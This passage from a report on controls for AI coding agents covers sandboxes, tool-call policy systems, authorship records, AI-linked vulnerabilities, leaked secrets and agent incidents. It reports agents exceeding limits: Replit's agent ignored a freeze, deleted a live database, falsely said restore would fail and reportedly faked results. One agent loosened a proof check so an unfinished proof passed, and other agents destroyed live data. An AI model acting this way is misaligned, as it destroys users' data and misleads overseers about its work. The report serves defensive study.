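The table can't be used to rank the controls because each was tested on different tasks and attacks. It does show that a control disrupts legitimate work heavily when that work needs the capability the control removes. Network isolation caused agents to fail 162 task checks, 161 of which involved required network access, while results on tests of the code itself barely changed. The list of forbidden commands improved the agents' work, mainly because it stopped them from copying a signing key into reports that were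 supposed to exclude such material.

The results also differed between tools, which the averages don't show. Limits on file locations stopped every attack effect in Codex but made no difference in Claude Code, where 39 of 40 effects occurred both with and without the limits. A company therefore has to test a control in the tool its developers use.

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tried to let agents do the work that network isolation blocks. In their small experiments, a strict sandbox prevented all observed harm, but agents completed only 6 of 8 ordinary runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another because they couldn't upload files. When a program outside the sandbox sent uploads to an approved address for them, the ordinary work succeeded again, but so did attacks that added a secret to an upload. Adding a check on the content of uploads preserved the ordinary work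 but missed two attacks. An allow-list has the same gap because it limits where an agent can send data but not what data it sends.

### CaMeL, Progent and the Verifier Tax

Other systems enforce rules on an agent's tool calls, so they can take the user's request into account. In CaMeL, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, one model plans the work from the user's request alone, and a second reads untrusted data but can't use tools. An interpreter tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every tool call against the policy before it runs. In the upload task, a bug report could supply a file name but couldn't add a step to the plan.

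Singh and Srinivasa report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on *AgentDojo*, a benchmark of mostly office errands, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Davidovich and colleagues put CaMeL's token use at 2.8 times the normal amount.

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against rules about the tool and its arguments. A model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A logic solver then determines whether each change would permit anything new. If it would, the change needs approval; otherwise it takes effect automatically. Only 6% of changes needed approval. Attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though every such change was approved in the test. Singh and Srinivasa report that the agent completed 79.4% of ordinary tasks without Progent and 76.3% with it.

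These small losses may not carry over to programming. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan midway. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks that all require this, a third of them about managing GitHub repositories. Four models completed none of these tasks with CaMeL and 3% to 25% with Progent, compared with 10% to 60% without a defence. The models are old and the benchmark is deliberately hard for fixed plans. But debugging also depends on what the agent finds along the way, so AgentDojo probably understates how much these defences reduce the number of tasks coding agents complete.

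A stricter control doesn't necessarily reduce the number of tasks agents complete. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much unnecessary permission five defences left open. Two left almost the same amount, but agents completed 37 percentage points more tasks under the slightly stricter one. Inconsistent controls can also block legitimate work. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), agents completed 88.9% of ordinary tasks, and the remaining refusals arose because the policy check and the sandbox allowed writing to different folders.

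In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested a model that reviews each proposed action and returns rejected ones for revision. They used two small models on airline and retail customer-service tasks. Agents with the reviewer used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, partly because the design also added a planning step. The reviewer caught up to 94% of rule-breaking proposals, but in every setting, at most 5.3% of runs achieved the goal without a violation.

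The share was at most 2.6% even without the reviewer, so the reviewer did not cause this low figure. Overall success changed by less than four points in every setting. The agents were already weak and seldom found an acceptable alternative after a rejection. The experiment also allowed an action after three rejections, though this affected only 28 runs. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no independent replication. The result is better evidence of how many tokens model review uses than of how current coding agents respond to a refusal.

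### Effects on developer speed

The sandbox itself adds little delay. *Airlock* (2026) measured an increase of only 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds per task, because agents spend most of their time waiting for the model. *Sandlock* (2026), a lighter system for Linux, adds about 5 milliseconds when a program starts.

Workarounds cause more delay. In Boundary-Bench, successful attempts under the strictest policy took 13% longer than successful control attempts by the same model at the same task. On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, the difference was 36%. A developer who works on something else in the meantime may hardly notice the delay.

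Under the strictest policy, Claude Sonnet 5 failed about 16 more of the 89 tasks, and its model charges rose by $24. If a developer paid $100 an hour spent only ten minutes on each extra failure, the labor would cost about $270, far more than the added model charges.

No developers took part in these experiments, so the results don't include the time people spend maintaining allow-lists and requesting exceptions, or any time saved if a sandbox makes it safe to show fewer approval prompts. Many Terminal-Bench tasks involve installing software, so a company that gives its agents machines with the right tools already installed would probably lose less from the restrictions.

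## Repository studies and the tracking of who wrote the code

Benchmarks and controlled experiments use tasks that researchers choose. To study the code that agents add to real projects, researchers first have to identify it. A company has the same problem after an incident. If the upload endpoint turns out to leak customers' files a year after release, the security team will want to know which model wrote it and where else that model's code is in use.

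Provenance can mean an answer to any of three questions:

- **Authorship.** Which model or person wrote this line, and when?
- **Resemblance.** Does the line match public code, and under what licence?
- **Integrity.** Has anyone altered the record since?

Different tools deal with each question, so a company that can answer one may know nothing about the others.

### Trailers and bot accounts

Most authorship records are either commit trailers or account names. A trailer is a line at the end of a commit message, such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude", which Claude Code adds when it commits under a developer's account. Other agents commit under their own accounts, such as `Copilot` for Copilot and `google-labs-jules[bot]` for Google's Jules. Both are easy to search for, and most research on agents in public repositories relies on them.

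Both describe a whole commit. If the agent writes the endpoint and the developer rewrites its database query before committing, the trailer doesn't show who wrote the query. Many teams also squash a pull request's commits into one when they merge it, which can mix an agent's work with a person's.

Whether a trailer appears depends on the tool's settings. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent or Human?* that Claude Code lets users replace its trailer with any text and that Cursor lets users and administrators turn theirs off. The default for crediting Copilot in the editor Visual Studio Code changed in three consecutive releases. A drop in marked commits may therefore only mean that a vendor changed a default.

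### Records for individual lines

A more detailed record shows which lines the agent wrote. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification from January, defines a common format for such records so that different tools can read them. For the upload endpoint, a record might look like this:

```json
{
  "version": "0.1.0",
  "id": "7d3c1f0e-5b2a-4c6d-9e8f-1a2b3c4d5e6f",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-03T10:00:00Z",
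  "vcs": {
    "type": "git",
    "revision": "3f9c2b7a1d4e5f60718293a4b5c6d7e8f9012345"
  },
  "files": [{
    "path": "src/upload.py",
    "conversations": [{
      "contributor": {
        "type": "ai",
        "model_id": "anthropic/claude-opus-5"
      },
      "ranges": [{ "start_line": 12, "end_line": 30 }]
    }]
  }]
}
```

The contributor can be `human`, `ai`, `mixed` or `unknown`. The record can also link to the conversation that produced the code. The model's name is optional, so a valid record may show only that some AI wrote lines 12 to 30. To find out who wrote a particular line today, a tool works backward:

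1. It uses git's blame command to find the last commit that changed the line.
2. It looks up the record for that commit and file.
3. It finds the range that contains the line.

This works until a colleague reformats the file. Git then attributes the line to the colleague's commit, and the search ends there. The draft allows each range to include a hash, a short code computed from its text, so that tools can recognise lines that have moved. But any edit changes the hash, so the hash helps only if the code moved unaltered.

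Agent Trace is unfinished. The formal schema requires a two-part version number, but the draft's examples, including the one above, use a three-part one. The draft also does not specify what should happen to records when developers rewrite a project's history. The reference code in Cursor's repository uses a hook to save a record whenever a file changes. In April, Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, advised teams to assess tools that use the format and named the coding tools Cline and OpenCode among its early supporters.

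### Storage in git notes

The Agent Trace draft doesn't specify where to store records. One option is a git note, a short text that git attaches to a commit but stores separately, so that adding it doesn't change the commit. Albu, Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Tracybot*, describe a tool that uses notes to connect lines of code with the prompts behind them:

1. Tracybot saves a hidden snapshot of the project just before the agent edits files and another just after. The difference between them is the agent's work.
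2. When the developer commits, a hook attaches a note that links the commit to its snapshots. It first discards snapshots that touched none of the committed files, so that private experiments stay on the developer's machine.
3. If the developer later amends or reorders commits, another hook moves the links to the rewritten commits.

Tracybot also has to determine when edited code no longer counts as the agent's. It compares the old and new versions of each changed block using BLEU, a text-similarity score, and still credits the agent if the score is above 0.75. That makes sense for renamed variables, but a security fix can be just as small. Tracybot may therefore still credit the agent with a query after a developer has fixed or introduced a vulnerability in it.

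In a survey, 24 people looked at screenshots of five such cases, and more than 83% agreed with Tracybot's attribution in four of them. They didn't use the tool, and most had little professional experience, so the survey shows that the threshold seems reasonable to people but doesn't measure how often Tracybot is right. Participants also found a choice between human and agent too crude for code that both had worked on.

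Git AI and Cursor Blame also record authorship by line, but they link each line to a whole session with the agent, which may cover several unrelated tasks. Storing the conversations also creates risks. If a developer pasted a customer's file into the prompt, the company has another copy to protect. Some respondents to Albu and colleagues' survey also warned that employers could use the records to monitor developers.

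### Signed records

A trailer is plain text, so a developer can add, change or delete it before sharing the commit. A digital signature makes later changes detectable. The signer uses a private key to sign the commit, including its message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the commit has not changed. GitHub signs its cloud agent's commits this way.

The signature shows who signed the commit and that it hasn't changed since, but not whether the trailer was true. A developer can validly sign a commit that is full of agent-written code but has no trailer.

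Signing a commit doesn't protect a note attached to it afterward, because Git stores the note elsewhere. Agent Trace has no signature field. Its examples use MurmurHash3, a fast hash that isn't designed to resist tampering, and anyone who changes the recorded lines can compute a new hash. A company that needs reliable evidence would have to sign the records itself or keep them in a log that developers can't edit. Horikawa and colleagues recommend that vendors put attribution into signed commit metadata that survives edits and squashing.

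### Matches with public code

A company may know that a model wrote the function that resizes uploaded images without knowing whether the model reproduced it from a public project. If it did, the project's licence may require the company to credit the original developer or even publish its own code. Agent Trace explicitly excludes copyright and training data, so a company needs a different tool to check for reproduced code.

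A code-matching filter compares new code with an index of public code. According to GitHub's documentation from 2025, Copilot checked each suggested completion, together with about 150 characters of the surrounding code, against public code on GitHub. Administrators could set Copilot to hide matching suggestions or to show them with links to the matching files and their licences. GitHub reported that less than 1% of suggestions matched.

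Even at one match per 1,000 suggestions, a team that accepts 20,000 suggestions a year would accept about 20 matches. Many of these would be harmless, since developers often write the same short function independently. A filter can miss copied code that the model has reworded, and according to GitHub's documentation, Copilot didn't check suggestions that the developer had altered.

GitHub's rate is for completions in an editor, where Copilot offers a few lines at a time, and may not apply to an agent that edits many files at once. Companies should also confirm that the filter covers the agents they use, because GitHub's file exclusion did not reach Copilot CLI until September 2026.

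### How incomplete the records are

Researchers can rarely check how much agent work goes unrecorded, because they usually don't know who wrote the code. One exception is a mathematics project described in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Under human supervision, agents wrote all of its 126,367 lines in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Of the 2,778 commits, 464 came from accounts named after agents, and another 324 had a trailer crediting an agent. These 788 commits are 28.4% of the total, and the other 1,990 look like human work.

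The gaps in the project's early records were unintentional. In the first months, the agents ran on the researchers' own computers and committed under whatever git identity was configured there. The team set up separate accounts and trailers only later. Many companies start using agents in the same informal way, so their early records are probably incomplete too, although one project can't show by how much.

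Unmarked agent work also gets into research data. AIDev, a widely used collection of GitHub pull requests, labels 6,618 of them as human. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) found that at least 5% of these openly disclosed using an agent. The share with undisclosed use is unknown.

Sometimes even close inspection can't establish whether AI wrote a contribution. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. Its commits had no agent signature, and the contributor said that they had used AI only to complete some lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the decision, but the available evidence doesn't show who was right.

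### Recognising an agent's commits without a record

Commits may contain clues to who wrote the code. Horikawa and colleagues tested this on 7.8 million commits from 1,226 GitHub repositories. They identified about 170,000 of the commits as the work of five agents, using trailers and accounts. They removed these signatures, trained detectors on some of the repositories and tested them on others.

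The best detectors reached an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.859. This means they gave a randomly chosen agent commit a higher score than a randomly chosen human commit about 86% of the time. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would reach 1.

Agents wrote only 5.9% of the commits in the test, and at that share the best detector's precision was 0.332, which is too low for it to replace missing trailers. The next table shows the expected results for 1,000 commits, calculated from the published precision and recall.

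| | Flagged as agent | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent commits** | 29 | 30 | 59 |
| **Human commits** | 59 | 882 | 941 |
| **Total** | 88 | 912 | 1,000 |

The detector misses half of the agent commits, and two thirds of the commits it flags are human. The real figures may be somewhat better, because the study counts any commit without a recognised signature as human, so some of the 59 false alarms could be unmarked agent work.

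Most of the clues that an agent wrote a commit come from how it describes its work. In a typical repository, the median commit message from Claude Code has 73 words, compared with 10 for people's messages. A detector that used only the length of the message and the number of changed lines and files reached an AUC of 0.789, compared with 0.716 for one that used only the code. When Horikawa and colleagues compared Claude Code's commits with human commits of similar size from the same repository and month, the AUC of the code-only detector fell to 0.533, which is close to guessing.

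A detector that depends on writing habits becomes less accurate when those habits change. One detector, whose training was fixed in June 2025, saw its AUC for Copilot fall from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recover to 0.78 by August. During the dip, fewer of Copilot's commits used its usual message template. Agents missing from the training data are even harder to detect. When the researchers left out Claude Code, the detector that had done best overall scored 0.524 on it. People's commit messages have also grown longer since AI assistants appeared, which makes them harder to distinguish from those written by AI.

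### Why another study reports 97%

*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) reports an F1 score of 97.2%. F1 combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high. The best detector from Horikawa and colleagues has an F1 score of about 40%, calculated from their published figures.

| | Question | What the detector examines | Share written by agents | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
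| Ghaleb, *Fingerprinting* | Which of five known agents wrote this? | Pull requests | 100% | 97% |
| Ghaleb, *AgenTag* | Agent or human? | Pull requests | Balanced sample | 89% |
| Horikawa and colleagues | Agent or human? | Single commits | 5.9% | about 40% |

The two studies don't conflict, because they tested different tasks. Ghaleb's first detector used no human-written pull requests and only identified which of five agents had written each one. Each agent has its own style. OpenAI's Codex, for example, writes long, multi-line commit messages. Codex also wrote 65% of the pull requests, so its F1 of 99% has the most weight in the average. Claude Code wrote only 1.4%, and the detector recognised 57% of those. If each agent counted equally, the average F1 would be about 89%.

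A pull request contains much more text than a commit, including a title and a description of the whole change, which probably helps explain why *AgenTag* separates agents from people well. *AgenTag*'s test also contained a far larger share of agent work than a real repository does. If half of the commits in Horikawa and colleagues' test had come from agents, the precision of the detector they tested would have been about 89% instead of 33%.

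A company could reasonably use a detector to choose which commits to examine first. But even among the 1% of commits that one of Horikawa and colleagues' detectors ranked as most suspicious, fewer than a third were known agent work, which is too weak a basis for accusing a developer of breaking a disclosure rule.

Vendors could make detection easier with a watermark. As the model writes, it slightly favours certain tokens chosen with a secret key, and a detector with the key checks whether those tokens appear more often than they would by chance. Code leaves little room for this, since a model can't replace a bracket or a function's name without breaking the program. It can still vary things like variable names, comments and layout, but developers and formatting tools routinely change these. A watermark in code is therefore likely to be weaker than one in prose, and ordinary editing may remove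 it.

### Vulnerabilities traced to AI-written commits

Trailers are incomplete, but they allow researchers to trace some real vulnerabilities to agents. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is a public list of such cases. Its methods page describes how the laboratory finds them:

1. It collects public advisories about vulnerable software and looks for the commit that fixed each flaw.
2. It uses git blame on the repaired lines to find the commit that introduced the flaw.
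3. It searches that commit for signatures of 40 AI coding tools.
4. If it finds one, a model examines the fix and judges whether the AI-marked commit really caused the vulnerability.

The last step matters because git blame can point to the wrong commit, such as one that only moved the faulty line. The laboratory acknowledges that the model can also make mistakes.

By 24 March 2026 the radar had scanned 46,831 advisories published since May 2025 and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools, 43 of them of critical or high severity. In one case, a flaw in the way the video tool MyTube registered passkeys let anyone become an administrator without logging in. Several other recent cases were also authorisation failures, which are hard for scanners to detect.

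Dividing 78 by 46,831 gives 0.2%, but this isn't the share of vulnerabilities that AI causes, because the laboratory could find a fix for only 24% of the advisories and can't trace a flaw without one. Missing trailers hide further cases. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*) that an earlier count of 74 was a lower bound. Zhao gave the example of OpenClaw, an AI agent project that appears to be largely AI-written and has more than 300 advisories. Most traces of AI had been stripped from its history, and the laboratory could confirm only about 20 cases.

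Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports six new cases in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. Agents are also writing much more code, so this increase doesn't show that their code is getting worse. In the repositories that Horikawa and colleagues used to test detectors over time, Claude Code's share of commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8% in about a year.

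People are also finding more flaws. Beale (2026), in *Security Fix Dynamics*, found that Linux kernel fixes between six months and a year old needed another fix about 40% more often in January to April 2026 than in 2025. If the projects on the radar resemble the kernel, better detection explains only part of the nearly sixfold increase in two months.

Beale's data also show that better record-keeping can make code look worse. Kernel developers mark a repair with a "Fixes" tag that names the faulty commit. Between 2015 and 2018, the share of fixes that themselves needed fixing seemed to rise by about 70%, but the share of commits with the tag tripled, which Beale thinks probably explains the rise. If more developers leave AI trailers in their commits, the radar's count could rise for the same reason.

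Agents also fix flaws, so a list of the flaws they introduce shows only part of their effect. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) looks for signs of agents in the commits that fixed published vulnerabilities. It treats these signs as possible evidence rather than proof, because a repository can have a rules file for an agent that did not write the fix. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that people had accepted or rejected without discussion, and found that 98.53% left the number of vulnerabilities in the project unchanged. Most of these changes probably had little to do with security, but the total also stays the same when a change removes one flaw and adds another. Most of the agents in the study often fixed the same type of flaw that they often introduced.

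### Rules that require disclosure

A project can ask contributors to disclose their use of AI, as the Linux kernel did in 2026. Its original guidance asked for a trailer naming the tool and the model, such as "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus", and a proposed addition to its contributor guide warned that leaving the trailer out "may impede the acceptance of your work". As It's FOSS reports in *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), agents may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, with which contributors certify their right to submit the code. A person therefore remains accountable for every patch.

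By July, developers disagreed about what the trailer was for. Brauner (2026), in the patch *coding-assistants*, proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming the model gave vendors free advertising and added little useful information. In the discussion of a separate patch to remove the requirement, a developer called the data "flawed at best" and its purpose unclear. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, replied that the trailer was already useful for many patches in the parts of the kernel he looks after. According to Beale, the kernel project dropped the request on 13 October, about nine months after introducing it.

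The kernel's experience suggests that a disclosure rule needs a clear use as well as a format. Developers use the older "Fixes" tag to link a fix to the commit it corrects, but a reviewer who reads "Assisted-by: LLM" still has to examine the patch as they would without the tag.

Horikawa and colleagues suggest that projects that need to know about agent use should require a commit trailer and check for it automatically before merging. Such a check can reject a commit from an agent's account that lacks the trailer, or require every contributor to declare whether they used AI. But it can't verify a declaration of "no AI", and detectors' precision is too low to rely on them for this.

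The law has so far been little help in tracking who wrote code. The EU AI Act's duty to mark AI output applies to the providers of AI systems, not to developers who commit code, and its list of text, audio, images and video doesn't mention source code. Albu and colleagues still argue that rules such as the Act push companies to credit AI clearly.

### Better audits and safer code

There is good evidence that records help people investigate software after it is written. Georgia Tech could not have linked any of the 78 vulnerabilities to a particular tool without the trailers, bot accounts and similar signatures in the commits. The kernel's "Fixes" tags let Beale compare about 67,000 repairs with about 53,000 ordinary commits. Among changes of similar size, up to 320 lines, the repairs needed further fixes 10% to 50% more often than the ordinary commits. A company with similar records could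 measure how often its own agents' work needs fixing, or find every file written by a model with a known weakness.

Some audits need more than the commit history. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) published the full session logs for a 21,000-line Python program written entirely by Claude. In 14.3% of cases where Claude generated code, the program's tests caught a real error before the commit. These errors appear only in the logs, so a company that reads only commits would overestimate how reliably its agent writes code the first time and would not see how much the agent depends on the tests.

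Auditors should be careful with the agent's explanations in such logs. Leith found that 94.3% of Claude's claims were accurate when it reported or verified a fact, but only 79.4% when it proposed a fix to the design. A stored explanation of why the upload endpoint is safe may help an investigator understand what the agent was trying to do, but it isn't evidence that the endpoint is safe.

In Lu and colleagues' project, the record of what had changed mattered more than the record of who had changed it. An agent that couldn't get a proof past an automatic check changed the check to accept an unfinished proof. An audit found this 14 minutes later, and the team restored the check before the change reached the main codebase.

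It is much less clear whether provenance records reduce the amount of unsafe code. None of these studies compares similar projects with and without such records, or measures whether developers merge fewer flaws when they know an agent wrote the code. The closest evidence is an eye-tracking experiment, cited by Albu and colleagues, in which practitioners changed how they reviewed code when it was labelled as AI-generated, and some used the prompt as a guide. More attention might help reviewers find more flaws, but a change in how they read code doesn't prove that they do.

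A company could also use the record to decide which checks to run, for example by running slower scans only on commits that have an agent's trailer or come from an agent's account. In Lu and colleagues' project, that rule would have skipped 1,990 agent-written commits. It is safer to run the same checks on all code and keep the records for investigations.

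## Records, incidents and interviews from organisations that use these controls

### GitHub's checks on agent-written code

GitHub runs the same checks on every coding agent that works directly in its repositories, whichever vendor made the agent. It launched the checks in October 2025 for its own Copilot agent. Besides the CodeQL, package and secret scans, the agent runs the project's tests and its linter, a program that checks code against style and other rules. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality*, Copilot also reviews the quality of the code and summarises any fixes it made in the pull request.

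In the upload task, the unapproved image package could still get through because the package check uses a public database of known problems, not the company's list of approved packages. The company needs a separate check to enforce that list.

In March 2026, GitHub let repository administrators turn off individual checks among Copilot coding agent's validation tools. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* gives the example of a project on which CodeQL takes a long time. In April, GitHub began running the checks at the same time instead of one after another, which cut validation time by 20%, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent's validation tools are now 20% faster*.

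Checks that run at the same time take as long as the slowest one. If they don't slow each other down, a saving of only 20% suggests that one check accounts for about 80% of the original total. That check is probably CodeQL, the only one that GitHub mentions as slow. If so, an administrator who wants much faster validation would have to give up the main scan for flaws in the code itself.

The 20% also applies only to validation time. If validation took five minutes of a 30-minute task, the change would save one minute, or about 3% of the total. GitHub doesn't give the actual times, whereas Meta reports CodeShield's scan times in milliseconds.

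In June, GitHub extended the checks to other vendors' agents, including Claude and Codex. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* says that the checks had by then "prevented hundreds of potential security leaks and vulnerabilities". This is evidence that they find problems in real work, but it lacks three things that a company would need to judge their value:

- **A total.** GitHub doesn't say how many pull requests it checked. If "hundreds" means 500, the checks prevented about two problems a day across all the repositories that used the agent. That could be one pull request in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand.
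- **An error rate.** The word "potential" leaves room for false alarms, and GitHub doesn't say how many findings someone confirmed. It also doesn't estimate how many flaws the checks missed or how often a repair broke the code.
- **A comparison group.** A human still has to review the agent's work, and many projects run their own scanners. Some of the problems would have been caught without GitHub's checks.

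The number seems low, given that the feature is on by default and available on every paid Copilot plan, and that agents often write insecure code in benchmarks. Agents may have fewer chances to make such mistakes in everyday tasks, CodeQL may miss most of the flaws, or GitHub may count only some of the findings.

GitHub could settle much of this with an experiment. For a random share of tasks, it could withhold the check results from the agent and give them to the human reviewer instead. It could then compare how many flaws reached the main codebase in each group and how long the pull requests took.

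### Leaked secrets in commits marked as AI-assisted

Leaked keys are easier to count than other flaws because a scanner can search public code for them at any time. In the press release for its yearly report on leaked secrets, GitGuardian (2026) said that commits made with Claude Code leaked secrets at a rate of about 3.2%, roughly twice the 1.5% baseline for all public GitHub commits in 2025. The 3.2% figure covers only commits with a trailer that credits Claude Code, though news reports often apply it to AI-assisted code in general.

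The full report, GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, also gives monthly rates, which change the picture considerably.

| Period | Secrets per 1,000 Claude Code commits | Secrets per 1,000 commits in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 32 | 15 (all public commits) |
| August 2025, the peak | 31 | about 13 (human commits) |
| December 2025 | 13 | about 13 (human commits) |

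The gap had closed by the end of the year. GitGuardian links the drop to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, and suggests that either the model or the way people worked with it had improved. But the rate was already falling after August, so the new model can't explain all of the drop.

The yearly rate of 32 per 1,000 also doesn't fit the monthly ones, since an average can't be higher than the peak. About 7.8 million of the 1.94 billion public commits (0.4%) were Claude Code commits, and 2.16 million of those date from December. Even if every other month had matched August's peak rate, the yearly average would have been about 26 per 1,000. GitGuardian doesn't explain the difference, but it may have used different counting rules for the two sets of figures.

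GitGuardian describes both percentages as shares of commits that leaked a key, but they appear to be secrets per 100 commits, because dividing the year's 28.65 million leaked secrets by 1.94 billion commits also gives 1.5%. A commit with three keys would then count three times.

Commit size may explain much of the gap. From April 2025, Claude Code commits contained about twice as many lines as the average commit, so the number of secrets per line may have been about the same. At the same rate per line, a company whose agents add far more code than its developers used to would leak more secrets in total.

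GitGuardian warns against reading the gap as "a simple tool failure", because developers decide what to commit and can override warnings. Claude Code may also have attracted less experienced programmers, who might have leaked more keys with any tool. The figures are weak evidence about guardrails, because GitGuardian doesn't know which of these developers had a secret scanner running, but they do show that many secrets still get past whatever checks people use.

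### How often developers override a secret block

GitHub's push protection scans each push and rejects it if it contains a recognisable secret. A developer can override the block by giving a reason. Microsoft's training course *Examine GitHub Push Protection* lists three acceptable reasons: the text isn't a secret, the secret has already leaked and someone plans to replace it, or the team is moving old code and will deal with its secrets separately. The alert stays open after an override, so a security team can still follow it up.

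GitHub shows each organisation how many pushes it blocked, how many blocks developers overrode, and which reasons they gave. We found no public figure for how often developers override these blocks across all of GitHub. Anthropic does publish the share of permission prompts that Claude Code users approve.

A company that looks up its override rate should also check a sample of the overrides. If developers override 30 of 100 blocks, the scanner may be raising false alarms, or developers may be pushing real keys because they are in a hurry. The reasons they select aren't enough to tell which, because "false positive" is also the easiest excuse for pushing a real key.

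Organisations can require a second person to approve each override request. GitHub (2024) added the average review time for these requests to its statistics, which is one of the few measures of delay that a company can get without running a study. The average doesn't include the time developers spend removing a secret from their commits, which is usually longer if the secret is in several commits.

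GitHub (2023) reported that its push protection feature had prevented 17,000 potential leaks in about a year and saved more than 95,000 hours of work replacing exposed secrets. That is about 5.6 hours per leak. The estimate assumes that every blocked secret would otherwise have leaked and that someone would then have spent hours replacing it.

The second assumption is doubtful. When GitGuardian retested secrets that had been valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Many teams apparently leave leaked keys in place because replacing them might break something. The time saved is therefore smaller than GitHub's estimate, but the security benefit is larger, because an attacker can use a leaked key for years if nobody replaces it.

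Push protection also looks mainly for secrets with a recognisable format, but only 55.4% of the secrets GitGuardian found in 2025 belonged to a specific service. GitGuardian says that keys from new AI vendors are more likely to get past GitHub's check. It found 113,000 leaked keys for DeepSeek, an AI company whose models became popular that year.

### The Replit database deletion

None of these checks would have stopped the best-known accident involving a coding agent, because the agent didn't need to commit any code to cause it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing Replit, a platform where people build applications by describing them to an agent. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

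Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. SaaStr reported that the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters, and that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. Lemkin's team had not realised that the development and live versions of the application shared one database. Any destructive command the agent ran during development therefore affected the live data.

| Control | State in July 2025 | What Replit changed |
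|---|---|---|
| Freeze on changes | Only a written instruction, which the agent ignored | Began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not edit |
| Separate test data | Absent | Separate development and production databases |
| Limit on the agent's access | Absent for the live data | The agent can no longer modify the production database |
| Restoring earlier data | Available, but the agent wrongly reported that it wouldn't work | Improved the restore system |

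Lemkin ignored the agent's report, tried the restore function and recovered the data. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page records that the agent also reportedly produced fake data and test results. An organisation that relies on an agent's account of the damage it caused may therefore make the wrong decision about recovery. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" isn't good evidence of what caused the incident either.

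Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that Replit made separate development and live databases standard for new applications. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can examine live data only through a read-only copy. When the user publishes a new version, Replit applies any structural changes to the live database. Before doing so, it flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a copy, and waits for the user's approval.

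Replit hasn't published the number of accidents before and after these changes. But statistics matter less here than for a scanner, because an agent without write access can't delete live records, however badly it misunderstands its instructions. The remaining risk is in the steps that people control. For example, if the agent renames a column and the user clicks through the publishing prompts without confirming the rename, Replit treats it as a deletion and drops the column's data.

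Replit also notes in its documentation that an application may use an outside database instead of the one Replit manages. The protection may not cover such a database if the agent can obtain its password. The separation also adds a step each time developers change the structure of the live database, though Replit doesn't say how long this takes.

### Later accidents

Such accidents can still happen with better models. A year after the Replit case, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the agent had unrestricted access and that backups restored only part of the data. The missing control was a limit on what the agent could change, which Replit had added in 2025.

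In April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of the software company PocketOS, reported that an agent running Claude Opus in Cursor had deleted three months of customer data in nine seconds. A person watching could hardly have read the command and stopped it in that time, so any effective check had to come before the command ran. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reports that Crane blamed the tool and the model, while many people online blamed Crane. An organisation is less likely to leave out such checks if it decides in advance who is responsible for them.

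A limit must also cover places an agent can reach indirectly. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* concerns junctions, a Windows feature that makes one folder point to another. If a project contains a junction, a command that appears to delete only project files may delete files elsewhere. A rule that checks the folder named in the command wouldn't detect this, but a sandbox that checks each file's real location could.

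News coverage of accidents is weak evidence of how common they are, and it isn't always accurate. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, wrongly describes Cursor as a product of Anthropic. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker, but Cyera sells a product for controlling agents. A list of accidents can't give a rate unless we also know how many sessions had no accident. Such lists also can't show how often guardrails work, because the accidents that guardrails prevent rarely make the news.

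The accidents are more useful for testing a company's controls. An administrator can ask whether an agent in that company could reach live data, which rule would stop a destructive command, and whether anyone has recently restored a backup. Some vendors now offer central settings for rules that stop destructive commands. GitHub, for instance, lets administrators of its business plans decide which agent operations to block, which need a person's approval and which can run without it.

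### How teams build rules into their checks

In *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five Swiss and Central European practitioners to learn how teams supervise AI-written code when it arrives faster than people can read it. The interviewees were a software architect who is also chief technology officer, an engineering manager at an energy utility, a team lead in construction software, and senior engineers at a digital agency and an industrial technology company.

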